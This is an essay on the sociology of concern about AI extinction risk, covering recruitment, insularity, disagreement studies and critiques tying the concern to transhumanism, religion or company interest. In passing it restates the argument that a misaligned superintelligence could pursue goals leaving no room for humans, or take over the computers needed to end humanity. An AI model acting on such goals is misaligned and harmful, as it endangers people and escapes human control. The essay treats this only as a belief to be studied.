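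Researchers post much of their work on the forums before publishing it in a journal, or instead of doing so. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a researcher must earn the trust of existing members, and its moderators do not consider a job in the field enough. Prize competitions are more open to outsiders, but the funder chooses the question and decides what counts as a good answer.

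Ahmed and colleagues argue that these practices reinforce one another and link the community's moral convictions to its claims about the world. Money made this easier. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's organisations and projects. The fund closed when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community survived.

Ahmed and colleagues explain well how a belief can last once a group holds it, but their analysis is weaker on whether this community is unusual. Economists also have their own journals, prizes, job market and habits of thought, and they hire one another's students. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, including the AI ethics researchers who study present harms such as discrimination by algorithms, so they had nothing to compare the community with. They also described a rich and well-organised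 movement, but when Tallinn started reading in 2007, there were no prizes or fellowships of this kind to attract him.

Ahmed has since gone further. According to the notes to a podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, she thinks the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American hostility to China. People who expect disaster soon do have a reason to recruit, and new recruits make the matter seem more pressing. But some of the urgency came from outside the community, since ChatGPT alarmed people who had been calm about AI for years. The point about China may fit recent policy debates, but it does not fit the young Yudkowsky, who was prepared to move his project to China to escape regulation.

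### Recruiting at universities

Donors began to pay for recruitment on a large scale after Karnofsky's change of mind in 2016. In July 2023 the Anchorage Daily News reported that Open Philanthropy, which he helped run, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on preparing people to work on the danger. The money paid for think tanks, grants, scholarships, prizes, online video and student groups. Over about a year and a half, clubs had appeared on about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe, including Harvard, MIT and Columbia. A new fellowship paid undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 for their group's expenses.

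Gabriel Mukobi, who helped to organise the club at Stanford, first cared about animal welfare and wanted to end animal farming. When he heard the theory that AI could wipe out humanity, during the pandemic, he found it hard to believe. He then joined Stanford's effective altruism club, and by 2022, after rapid progress in AI, the warnings seemed prescient to him.

He was the kind of person who joins a club devoted to doing the most good (selection), other members exposed him to the argument (persuasion), and the technology improved while he was thinking about it (outside events). Nobody can tell from this one case what would have happened if any of the three had been missing.

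When Mukobi announced the AI group in 2022, he drew his plan as a tree. A broad group of students formed the soil, and the organisers would "funnel" the most promising of them up through the roots and trunk. Lofland and Stark had also compared their seven conditions to a funnel, with each condition leaving fewer possible converts. Recruiters for banks and sports teams work similarly, so the resemblance does not make the club a cult. Mukobi told the newspaper that he understood why some people worried it was one.

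The decision to "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors" was a more troubling part of the plan. Mukobi wanted to protect the group's reputation in a field that some people considered disreputable. But professors who reject the argument are the most likely to know what, if anything, is wrong with it. Students who meet only sympathetic experts can get the impression that informed people agree.

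In his email inviting students to the group's seminar, he promised a world free of disease and poverty if AI went well and warned of extinction if it didn't. He didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism. He offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to the introduction, and the seminar counted for course credit. By the summer of 2023, 100 students had completed the group's second set of discussions.

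Critics think people adopt the view because of the money. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's AI ethics team, said the conversation about AI had been "hijacked". Large payments give students a reason to stay in the movement and keep any doubts to themselves. The payments explain less well why student leaders believed in the first place, since the fellowship went to people already willing to lead a group. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had concentrated on these risks partly because others were neglecting them as too speculative.

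Comparing the two teachers of Stanford's class on extinction is more informative than looking at any single student, because they worked together but seem to have reached different views on AI. Edwards had spent decades studying nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby is an epidemiologist. They began designing the class in 2018 and shared more than $1.5 million in grants from Open Philanthropy to start a research initiative. Luby seems to find the arguments about AI persuasive. Edwards thinks that for the next 20 or 30 years, too many people will be in the loop for a machine to take over all the computers needed to end humanity. He still considers climate change the bigger threat, though because of ChatGPT he now believes there should be room to think about AI safety.

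Both men had the same course, the same funder and many of the same students, but reached different conclusions. Exposure and money therefore do not determine what a person believes, at least for senior academics with careers of their own. An undergraduate with no other source of income or standing may be easier to influence.

Edwards had expected the students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more interested in superintelligence, even though Stanford's AI safety club did not yet exist. This was probably a selection effect, since a class on human extinction attracts students who think about the subject.

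### Is the community too closed?

If people mostly hear the argument from those who already accept it, errors in it may go uncorrected for a long time. People inside the field have been debating this problem. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers who worry about existential risk have built their own system of training, funding and publication, and have lost much of the outside scrutiny that universities provide. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is Transformer's main funder and one of the donors the article discusses, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of the movement.

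Krueger asked AI safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in the usual places. They told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write that kind of paper, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to do it. Some reasons for avoiding journals are good. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety research group Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Many other AI researchers post their work online without waiting for reviewers.

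But people who expect superintelligence within a few years will find it easiest to justify skipping the checks, which might have shown that they were wrong to expect it so soon. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked at ten papers from the field and found that none reported an independent test of its central claim, though nine discussed their own limitations. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with such a small sample, the true share of papers that report an independent test could be as high as 28%.

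In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the community is. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from the 102,329 that twelve AI conferences published between 2020 and 2025, then mapped who had co-written papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

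This supplies some of the comparison that Ahmed and colleagues lacked. Of the collaborations that involved a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, while 68.2% of those that involved an ethics researcher were with another ethics researcher. By this measure, safety researchers are only slightly more closed than the ethics researchers who criticise them.

The measure has limits. Half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work that touched on both subjects, so the two fields are less separate than the main figure suggests. "Safety" in this study also includes technical topics, such as making systems robust, and people who research those may have no opinion about extinction. The study left out papers that appeared only on forums or as preprints, where much of the argument about existential risk takes place. Counting co-authors also misses people who never write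 together but change their minds after reading each other's work.

Insiders disagree with one another more than the charge of insularity suggests. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted to some degree the standard story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. When McLean asked what mistakes the movement had made, the most common answers included being too insular and not thinking independently enough. Everyone he approached already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews leave out people who had considered the idea and dropped it. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute was available, so the sample probably missed some of the most pessimistic people.

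### What believers and sceptics disagree about

People might reject the warning because they expect a different outcome, or because they would welcome the one it describes. New evidence can change what people expect, but evidence alone will not make them mind an outcome they want.

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews on the Lex Fridman Podcast, whose guests include many prominent people in AI. A version from September 2026 covers 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. The researchers used language models to break each guest's case into a conclusion and its supporting premises. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked their answers against the source and decided the final version. Two people then checked 200 of the arguments. They found nothing invented, and neither had reservations about 196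 of them.

For existential risk, the researchers formed 9,182 pairs of arguments, matching one that had an optimistic conclusion with one that had a pessimistic conclusion, and judged that 7,526 of the pairs really disagreed. They then looked for the premises on which each pair disagreed. They called a disagreement a "root" if it did not depend on another disagreement.

Simply counting these disagreements would be misleading, because speakers use some kinds of premise more often than others. If 30% of the premises in a pair of arguments are about causes, about 30% of the disagreements should be about causes even when no kind of premise is especially contentious. The table compares the expected share with the actual one.

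| Kind of premise | Example of a question at issue | Expected share of root disagreements | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Could well-behaved AIs contain the damage from a bad one? | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Will AI improve gradually enough for safety work to keep up? | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | Have people always found countermeasures to new technology? | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Is this outcome good or bad? | 16.6% | 11.1% |

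The speakers mostly disagreed about how AI works and what it will do. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks gradual development will keep the danger manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

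Truong and colleagues sum up the dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something its makers can anticipate and control. Some argue that because people design AI, it will lack the drives evolution gave to animals. Pessimists expect it to develop abilities and failures nobody foresaw. Their most common argument, made by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no room for humans.

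People often leave their values unstated, so a study of transcripts could miss them. The researchers tried to reconstruct the missing premises, and 42.5% of the value judgements in their data were only implied. They also point to a separate project, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, in which opposing experts worked together for months and hidden values had plenty of time to come out. Its sceptical side consisted of two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. According to Truong and colleagues, that project also traced the disagreement to differing views about causes and forecasts, not about morality.

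This may partly reflect who took part, since someone who thinks it would be fine for machines to replace humanity has little reason to say so on a popular podcast. Krueger met AI researchers who were looking forward to that outcome, and the young Yudkowsky had been willing to accept it.

A bigger limitation is that the reasons people give in public may not be the reasons they came to believe. Truong and colleagues say their method assumes only that speakers are trying to be coherent, not that they are sincere. A guest who accepted the view because his friends did would still defend it with premises about superintelligence.

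The result fits several of the life stories. Krueger already feared what AI might do, and he acted when Hinton's lectures changed his forecast of when it would arrive. Elmore and Meindertsma had known the argument for years before chatbots made it feel urgent. All three changed a forecast or began to take one seriously, and none says they started caring about human survival only then.

### Telling selection from persuasion

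A seminar on extinction by AI can attract students who already worry about it, so comparing those who complete it with the whole student body can overstate how much it persuades people. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of a university's students worry about extinction by AI, compared with 60% of those who have completed the seminar. If 40% of those who completed it were already worried when they applied, selection explains 30 of the 50 percentage points between the two groups, and only 20 points appeared during the seminar.

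Even those 20 points may not all be due to the seminar. If a company released an impressive new AI system that term, some of the students would have become worried anyway. The organisers could measure the seminar's effect by allocating places by lottery. If worry rose from 40% to 60% among applicants who got a place and from 40% to 52% among those who didn't, the seminar would account for 8 of the 20 points.

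None of the research on how people adopt the view makes this kind of comparison. The effective altruism surveys did not follow the same people over time. McAdam's study included applicants who stayed at home, but all the applicants had already chosen the cause. Ahmed and colleagues studied a community, not the people who might have joined it, and Truong and colleagues studied arguments from people who had already made up their minds.

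A trial could also separate the effect of the argument from the influence of friends. Some applicants could study the readings alone, as Tallinn did, while others discussed them with a group of believers. A third group could discuss them with both believers and well-informed sceptics. If people who read alone became as worried as those who joined a group of believers, Lofland and Stark's emphasis on friendship would look wrong for this belief. If only the company of believers had an effect, critics would have good evidence that much of the persuasion comes from social pressure.

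The researchers would have to follow everyone they assigned, including students who dropped out after the first week. Otherwise students who found the argument silly would be missing from the results, and the seminar would look more persuasive than it was. The researchers should also ask about careers a year or two later, because someone can raise their estimate of the danger in a questionnaire and then do nothing about it.

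By the usual statistical standards, such a trial would need about 600 people in each group to reliably detect a difference between 52% and 60%. Stanford's club had 100 students in one set of discussions, so organisers on many campuses would have to cooperate.

Programmes that admit people on merit could study their own effects without randomising admission. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years, and that it is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. If the organisers score applicants, they could compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it, who would be much alike in other ways. But hardly anyone applies to such a programme without already taking the danger seriously, so this comparison would mostly show what turns believers into full-time researchers. An introductory seminar that also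 attracted students who came for course credit or free bubble tea would be better for studying how people come to believe.

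## Is the concern a product of transhumanism, religion or self-interest?

Some critics think the fear of human extinction from AI came from transhumanism. Others compare it to a religion, or accuse technology companies and their investors of promoting it for money. These explanations conflict more than the critics usually notice. If company heads invented the fear to sell products, transhumanists can't have started it on mailing lists in the 1990s.

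### A transhumanist inheritance

Transhumanism is much older than the Extropians. *Cosmos-Politanism* (Bell and Taillandier, 2024) traces the modern version to Britain after the First World War, when two socialist scientists hoped that humanity would take charge of its own evolution. The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane predicted in 1924 that embryos would one day grow outside the womb. Five years later the crystallographer J.D. Bernal imagined people grafting new sensory and motor mechanisms onto their bodies. Computing and AI did not become part of these hopes until the early Cold War.

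In *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, the historian of political thought Apolline Taillandier traces transhumanism's later shift from utopias to warnings of catastrophe. Some transhumanists expected revolutionary change, others gradual progress through the ethical use of enhancement. A more conservative version of transhumanism aimed to preserve intelligence and civilisation by reducing existential risk. A transhumanist could therefore go from trying to speed up the future to trying to protect it without abandoning transhumanism.

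This history makes transhumanism a good explanation of why the concern appeared where it did. Transhumanists already believed that machines could far surpass people, at a time when most AI researchers avoided the subject. They also thought humanity might have an immense future in space, so they saw more at stake than people who expected life to go on much as before. Anyone who holds both beliefs has a reason to ask what could go wrong. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Sandberg all came out of the small Extropian circle, which is hard to attribute to chance.

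They also kept their hopes after turning to safety. Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, quotes a 2018 remark by Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people at almost everything. Soares thought that never building AGI would be a tragedy on an astronomical scale, comparable to AGI wiping us out.

Transhumanists disagreed too much for their shared beliefs to settle what they should fear. Bell and Taillandier call transhumanism a constellation of ideas rather than a single ideology. Max More, the leading Extropian, rejected the authority of states, while Bostrom wanted governments and markets together to control dangerous technology worldwide. In *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales* (2021), Taillandier found partly conflicting ideas of how a posthuman future would come about. One relied on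 individuals' freedom to remake themselves, another on the market's ability to organise knowledge, and another on adding up everyone's interests over the long term. Bostrom's calculations about future lives fit the last of these, while an Extropian who trusted the market had more reason to want technology developed quickly.

Transhumanism made people more likely to think about the danger early, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient for concern. Ray Kurzweil, probably the best-known transhumanist, expects superintelligence to go well. Norbert Wiener based his 1960 warning on the theory of feedback, and his argument required only a fast machine with a badly stated goal. Martin Rees came to the subject through nuclear weapons and Huw Price through a conversation in a taxi, and neither has a known transhumanist past.

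### Was there a plan?

Mollie Gleiberman, a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp when she wrote her working paper, makes a much stronger claim. She calls effective altruism "a Trojan horse for transhumanism". Her account runs as follows:

1. By the late 1990s, the Extropians' libertarian politics and unlimited optimism had become an embarrassment to transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously.
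2. These transhumanists therefore presented their project as humanitarian. At first they promised that new technology would save lives, and later they promised to protect humanity from its dangers.
3. Effective altruists first asked donors to help poor people in distant countries. They then extended the same reasoning to people who are distant in time.
4. The movement's funders paid for research on AI and biotechnology in the name of safety, and so helped to create the technologies transhumanists had always wanted.

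Her most important document for the second step is a 2002 strategy text by James Hughes, one of the transhumanists who had broken with the Extropians' politics. Hughes thought the movement would win more support if it focused on safety and fairness. He told transhumanists to reject their "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and accept that governments must make the new technologies safe, effective and available to everyone.

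Gleiberman also shows that transhumanists compared charities by results before effective altruism existed. In 2002 the Singularity Institute told donors that the Singularity was the most effective way it knew to use a given sum to do real good for the greatest number of people. Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns to end ageing, argued in 2006 that research on ageing would do more good than feeding the hungry, because more than 100,000 people die every day of causes that rarely kill the young.

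These documents show that some transhumanists thought carefully about how to present themselves, but not that anyone made up a danger. In the passages Gleiberman quotes, Hughes recommends safety as a way to win support for technology and says nothing about warning people of extinction. Bostrom was already giving that warning in the 1990s. In 1998 Yudkowsky told the Extropians' own mailing list that superintelligences might take people apart for spare atoms, and he had no need to convince those readers that he was a moderate.

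The evidence for the third step is weaker. Hughes wrote seven years before Toby Ord and William MacAskill started Giving What We Can. The movements were connected, since Ord had published a paper with Bostrom in 2006 on people's bias towards the status quo. But calling something a Trojan horse implies that people inside it know its purpose. A letter or minutes from about 2009 in which the founders described poverty as a way of leading donors to transhumanism would support Gleiberman's claim. She quotes no such document, and for the statement that poverty was a stepping stone she cites other work of her own.

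She does have evidence that effective altruists told beginners mostly about malaria nets and more involved members about the long-term future. Ozy Brennan, defending the movement against another critic in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, answers a similar charge by pointing out that all social movements raise money, court influential people and try not to put newcomers off. This is true, but it doesn't show that they always do so honestly. Still, withholding an unpopular conclusion from beginners wouldn't show that effective altruists had planned from the start to reach it.

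The movement's later history also makes a plan seem unlikely. Holden Karnofsky, who ran its best-known charity evaluator, publicly criticized the Singularity Institute in 2012 and took years to change his mind.

Gleiberman's list of grants is more useful. Open Philanthropy, the movement's main funder, gave more than $8.3 million for Irina Conboy's research on ageing and almost $3 million to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that maps the brain, which Gleiberman calls the first step towards digital minds. A transhumanist would certainly approve of both grants, but so might someone who wanted to treat the diseases of old age or understand the brain. Open Philanthropy also funds work on farm animals. The grants are evidence of shared interests, but they don't show which reason led Open Philanthropy to make them.

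She also writes that effective altruists consider it wrong to halt or ban work on superintelligence, and many did. But when her paper came out in the spring of 2023, Yudkowsky and the Future of Life Institute were both calling for AI developers to stop or pause. Bill Joy had proposed giving up dangerous technologies in 2000. People secretly campaigning to build superintelligence would be unlikely to ask governments to forbid it.

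Gleiberman herself acknowledges that effective altruists hold diverse views, that many of them don't fully realise they are promoting these technologies, and that they may speed up harm by accident. Given these concessions, her paper supports a different but serious charge, that people who feared AI helped to build it, which could be true without anyone having planned it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

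The philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL while working on a paper with the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru. It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the Singularity to bring about a far better world. Cosmists hope that people will merge with their technology, copy their minds into computers and spread through the universe.

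In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements form a single bundle, because each grew out of earlier ones and they involved many of the same people. In Torres's account, their members look forward to a future in which advanced technology brings abundance, very long lives and trillions of people in space, and they see building AGI as the most direct route to it. As AGI came to seem closer, some members began to fear that it would destroy humanity and prevent this future.

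Torres's best evidence is what Yudkowsky wrote when asked how many people may die to prevent AGI. He replied that enough survivors must remain to reproduce and feed themselves, because there would still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". Someone who cared only about people now alive would not have set the limit there. In Yudkowsky's case at least, the old hope of reaching the stars still affects how he weighs the danger.

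In their 2024 paper, Gebru and Torres trace much of the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, according to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary by Gebru's research institute, DAIR. They argue that the same prejudices, including racism and contempt for disabled people, remain widespread among those building AGI. The link between eugenics and early transhumanism is well documented. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Haldane also favoured a limited kind of eugenics, although Bell and Taillandier note that he attacked mainstream eugenicists for using obsolete biology to justify inequality.

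This ancestry explains the wish to improve human beings better than it explains the fear of machines. Neither Wiener's example of the bottle factory nor Price's argument about the size of a baby's head draws on eugenics.

Brennan grants that the acronym picks out real shared beliefs. A medieval peasant would notice that Democrats and Republicans both believe in elections and free speech, even though they seem to disagree about everything. In the same way, Yudkowsky and the investor Marc Andreessen both assume that AI will largely determine the future and that humanity's descendants should settle space. But Brennan objects that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all, even though many effective altruists worry about AI without accepting transhumanism.

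Torres's definition makes this mistake easy. It counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven movements, so an effective altruist who accepts longtermism qualifies even if she doesn't want to live for 200 years. Globaia's digest of the 2024 paper includes the caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views. This caveat makes the thesis fairer but less useful for explaining why any particular person is afraid.

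Andreessen is the hardest case for the ideological explanation. He once described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, but he thinks disaster from AI is very unlikely and calls developing AI a moral obligation. If he and Yudkowsky share an ideology, it can't explain their disagreement. Brennan thinks most of the disagreement over priorities is about factual questions, such as whether AI might kill everyone within 30 years. The podcast study by Truong and colleagues suggests the same.

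Torres, once a longtermist, now considers the whole bundle dangerous. But they have also written that technology is far more likely to cause human extinction than to save us from it, and they support a moratorium on AI research. Brennan quotes this to show that Torres asks for larger sacrifices than the people they criticise. Torres's position also shows that someone can reject the transhumanist future completely and still think technology may end humanity.

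### The comparison with religion

Robert Geraci, a professor of religious studies, has made the most careful comparison between beliefs about AI and religion. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2008), he identified three elements of early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world: a feeling of not belonging in this world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the expectation of living there in purified bodies. He found the same elements in popular science books about robots.

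*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010) adds that both the ancient and modern writers considered the change inevitable. But Geraci was mostly describing Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec, who hoped for intelligent machines. The table compares their beliefs with those of the people who feared such machines.

| Feature | Ancient apocalyptic writing | Moravec and Kurzweil | The advocates of concern |
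|---|---|---|---|
| Unhappiness with present life | Evil makes good people suffer | The body limits the mind and then dies | Some want to defeat ageing, but the warning does not depend on it |
| A perfect new world | God's kingdom | A virtual world inside computers | Possible, if the machine has the right goals |
| New bodies | Angelic bodies | Minds copied into machines | Some hope for this |
| Inevitability | God has planned it | Evolution leads to it | Many think the machines will come, but not that the outcome is fixed |

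Geraci's comparison therefore fits the hope for AI better than the fear of it. It fits the young Yudkowsky very well, since he made reaching the Singularity his interim meaning of life. He had to lose his faith in salvation by machine before he could become an advocate of concern about AI risk.

Ali (2019), a lecturer in computing, extended Geraci's idea from the Singularity to existential risk and connected it with race. The concern does resemble religion in some ways. Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". Predicted dates have also come and gone, as they do for preachers of the end of the world. I. J. Good guessed 1978, Yudkowsky hoped to finish his machine by 2010, and Vernor Vinge set 2023 as the limit in his abstract. No superintelligence had arrived by any of these dates, but the general expectation remained. That may be a sign of faith, but engineers also miss deadlines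 for things they eventually build.

The concern differs from religious prophecy in other ways. Ord, for example, put the risk from AI at about one in ten, and prophets don't usually describe the end of the world as unlikely. Yudkowsky's near-certainty is closer to prophecy, but even he predicts disaster only if people build superintelligent AI, which they could agree by treaty not to do. People have no such way to prevent the end in the ancient texts Geraci studied.

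Advocates have also changed their minds in public and explained why, as Yudkowsky did in 2008 and Karnofsky in 2016. People publicly join and leave religions too, so this is weaker evidence against the religious explanation than it seems. The Singularity Institute's response to Karnofsky's criticism is stronger evidence, because its director read a draft and accepted many of the complaints, and churches don't usually respond to heretics that way.

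Resemblance doesn't prove influence either. Geraci's best evidence that religion shapes ideas about technology comes from Japan, where many people are used to finding spiritual power in objects as well as living things. Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories brought in their first robots, and Japanese writers on robotics gave machines a sacred place without invoking an apocalypse. This suggests that Western writers drew on the traditions around them. But Japan and the United States differ in many ways besides religion, and the comparison covers how people welcome robots rather than why they fear them.

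The answer also depends on how religion is defined. Geraci uses the historian David Chidester's definition of religion as working out what it means to be human in relation to the superhuman and the subhuman. Anyone who thinks seriously about superintelligence is religious in that sense, including people who think it is impossible. Torres calls TESCREAL essentially a religion for atheists who missed the old heaven and invented a new one. Brennan replies that atheists have long looked for meaning in improving this world, and is in favor of religion if that is enough to make a community religious.

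Optimists and worriers could regard such beliefs very differently, as Joy's case shows. Geraci lists Joy's 2000 article among criticisms that faith in transcendent machines leads people to undervalue human bodies and lives. Joy was horrified when he read Kurzweil, and then took up the cause of stopping these technologies.

### Did company heads invent the danger?

The claim that concern about extinction by AI began as advertising became common in 2023, when the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement about the risk. The suspicion has some basis. A machine that might end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Talk of future extinction can also distract people from present harms such as discrimination and misinformation. Gleiberman describes a further advantage, which she calls inoculation: people who are first to admit the worst about their product look responsible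 and get to define the problem.

However, the claim is false as an account of where the idea came from. Good, Wiener, Vinge and Bostrom all published their warnings before the founding of DeepMind, the oldest of the companies whose heads signed the statement.

In some cases the concern came before the company. Shane Legg was arguing with Yudkowsky about how to make AI safe in 2008, two years before he co-founded DeepMind. Sam Altman praised *Superintelligence* before he co-founded OpenAI. Torres also thinks the concern came first, writing that longtermists were partly responsible for the founding of both companies. The TESCREAL thesis is therefore incompatible with the claim that these companies invented the fear.

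The dates can't show why company heads repeat the warning now. They may believe it and also find it useful. One clue is what they stood to gain or lose by speaking out. When most people found the idea ridiculous, Legg had little to gain by raising it. By May 2023 hundreds of others were signing the same one-sentence statement, so a signature was a much weaker sign of sincerity.

A company can profit from saying that superintelligence is possible, that somebody will build it anyway, and that careful people should therefore build it first, but it can't profit in the same way from concluding that nobody should build it. Gleiberman is right that the claim of inevitability matters most, because it rules out the remedy that would hurt the companies. Bostrom made much the same claim in 2002 with nothing to sell, so it isn't necessarily dishonest, but a company that uses it has an obvious reason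 not to examine it very hard.

Gebru and Torres raise another difficulty, which remains even if every company head is sincere. In the abstract of their paper, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but can't properly test something as undefined as AGI. If they're right, nobody can check a promise to build "safe AGI", and DAIR says companies use such language to avoid accountability. This is a good reason to ask a company exactly what it has tested, but a poor reason to dismiss the danger, since a powerful machine sounds more dangerous if nobody can properly test it.

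Companies don't control the argument in any case. Guido Reichstadter held a 30-day hunger strike outside Anthropic because he believed the same warning, and groups that want a ban on superintelligence use company heads' own statements to argue against them.

### Do the donors profit?

Gleiberman also argues that longtermism suits the movement's donors, many of whom made or invested their money in AI, biotechnology or cryptocurrency. For example, she notes that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and that OpenAI later released ChatGPT, which set off a race to build larger models. Open Philanthropy also gave $5.5 million to launch a centre for AI safety at Berkeley. Pieter Abbeel, a researcher affiliated with the centre who shared a further safety grant of more than $1.1 million, co-founded a company that makes warehouse robots. Gleiberman thinks such robots do more to protect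 business owners from their workers than to protect humanity from AI.

The examples show that money for safety can end up helping the industry, but not that the donors wanted this or earned anything from it. A grant gives the donor no shares, so someone who wanted to profit from OpenAI would have done better to invest in it. Donors could still gain indirectly, through a better reputation or friendlier regulation, and Jaan Tallinn and Musk funded AI companies as well as warnings about them.

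Profit is least convincing as a motive for the earliest gifts, such as James Martin's to Oxford and Tallinn's to the Singularity Institute, which came before DeepMind existed. The first advocates also had little to gain, because almost none of the jobs, prizes and forums that Ahmed and colleagues describe existed when they took up the cause. Many people's livelihoods now depend on others taking the danger seriously, which can help explain why people stay in the field but not why the first advocates entered it.

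### The dispute over Adam Becker's book

The science writer Adam Becker combines all these criticisms in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He attacks the belief of Musk, Altman, Jeff Bezos and others that the only good future is one in which trillions of people live in space, practically immortal, with superintelligent machines to serve them. He considers this vision implausible and immoral, and thinks its believers have no right to decide everyone else's future.

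Reviewers mostly responded to the book's attack on the billionaires. Dave Karpf, who teaches a class on the history of the digital future, praised the book as "a serious treatment of unserious ideas". A press reviewer quoted by Book Marks thought Becker was sharpest on longtermism and credited him with bringing out the almost spiritual side of Silicon Valley's utopianism.

*More Everything Forever*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that goes through the book, is less favourable. The reviewer expected the familiar left-wing criticism of effective altruists and rationalists, essentially the TESCREAL thesis again, and reported finding it. This is more a complaint than a rebuttal, since a familiar argument can still be right. But it does point to a limit of the book as an explanation of the early advocates. Most of the people Becker attacks in his summary of the vision are rich men who want to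 build the future he describes, while Rees, Wiener and Joy had no such plans.

Becker's argument that superintelligent machines are bad science has wider implications than his argument about motives. If he is right about the science, Kurzweil's hopes and Yudkowsky's fears are both mistaken, regardless of who funded them. But if such machines are possible, the billionaires' love of space travel is not evidence that they would be safe.

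## Do the advocates' backgrounds tell us whether they were right?

Eliezer Yudkowsky got the idea of the Singularity from a science fiction writer, and Nick Bostrom found his first allies among people who hoped to live forever. Neither fact shows that they were wrong about AI. Accepting or rejecting a claim just because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Chemists accept the structure because it explains how benzene behaves.

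How someone came to hold a belief matters more when other people can't check it for themselves. Few people have time to work through the arguments about superintelligence, so most rely partly on someone else's judgement. The way that person reached their view is then evidence about whether it is right, just as a neighbour who saw a burglar is a better witness than one who only heard about him.

### How much a warning is worth

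A warning should make you more confident that a danger is real only if the speaker was more likely to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. Under Bayes's rule, you multiply your prior odds that the danger is real by the ratio of those two probabilities.

Suppose you initially think there is a 5% chance the danger is real, which is odds of 1 to 19. The numbers in the table are invented.

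| Speaker | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it is not | Ratio | Your new belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technology enthusiast | 0.10 | 0.02 | 5 | About 21% |
| A habitual campaigner | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | About 5.5% |

The enthusiast's warning raises the probability of danger from 5% (odds of 1 to 19) to about 21% (5 to 19). The campaigner is five times as likely as the enthusiast to warn of a real danger, but his warning barely changes your belief because he would probably have given it even if there were no danger.

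If a friend of the enthusiast passes on the warning without checking it, the probability stays at about 21%, because the friend would have repeated it whether or not it was true. If you mistake him for an independent witness, you will multiply the odds by 5 again, to 25 to 19, or about 57%.

It also matters how you came to hear the warning. Suppose 100 enthusiasts each make up their own minds. If the danger isn't real, the chance that at least one of them warns about it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If it is real, the chance is almost 100%. Learning only that at least one enthusiast has changed his mind therefore gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.15, and your belief rises to 5.7%. To get a better estimate, you would need to know how many enthusiasts were not alarmed, and nobody has that number for the early arguments about AI.

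### The early advocates as witnesses

Yudkowsky and Bostrom resemble the enthusiast. Both wanted superintelligence, and Yudkowsky had to give up the plan he had devoted his life to. For a similar reason, Holden Karnofsky's change of mind is some evidence that the advocates were right, since he had publicly criticised Yudkowsky's institute.

Guido Reichstadter, who had protested about climate change and abortion rights before he took up AI, looks more like the campaigner. But a campaigner's alarm is poor evidence of danger only if he campaigns about imaginary dangers as readily as real ones. Climate change is real, so 0.45 may be too high a figure for him.

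Many of the advocates learned the argument from one another, as Jaan Tallinn did from Yudkowsky. They also examined it for themselves, and any of them might have found a flaw and said so. But if the argument has a flaw that clever people outside the field tend to miss, they would all have missed it. Norbert Wiener's view is more independent evidence, because he reached the point about badly stated goals decades earlier from his own work on feedback.

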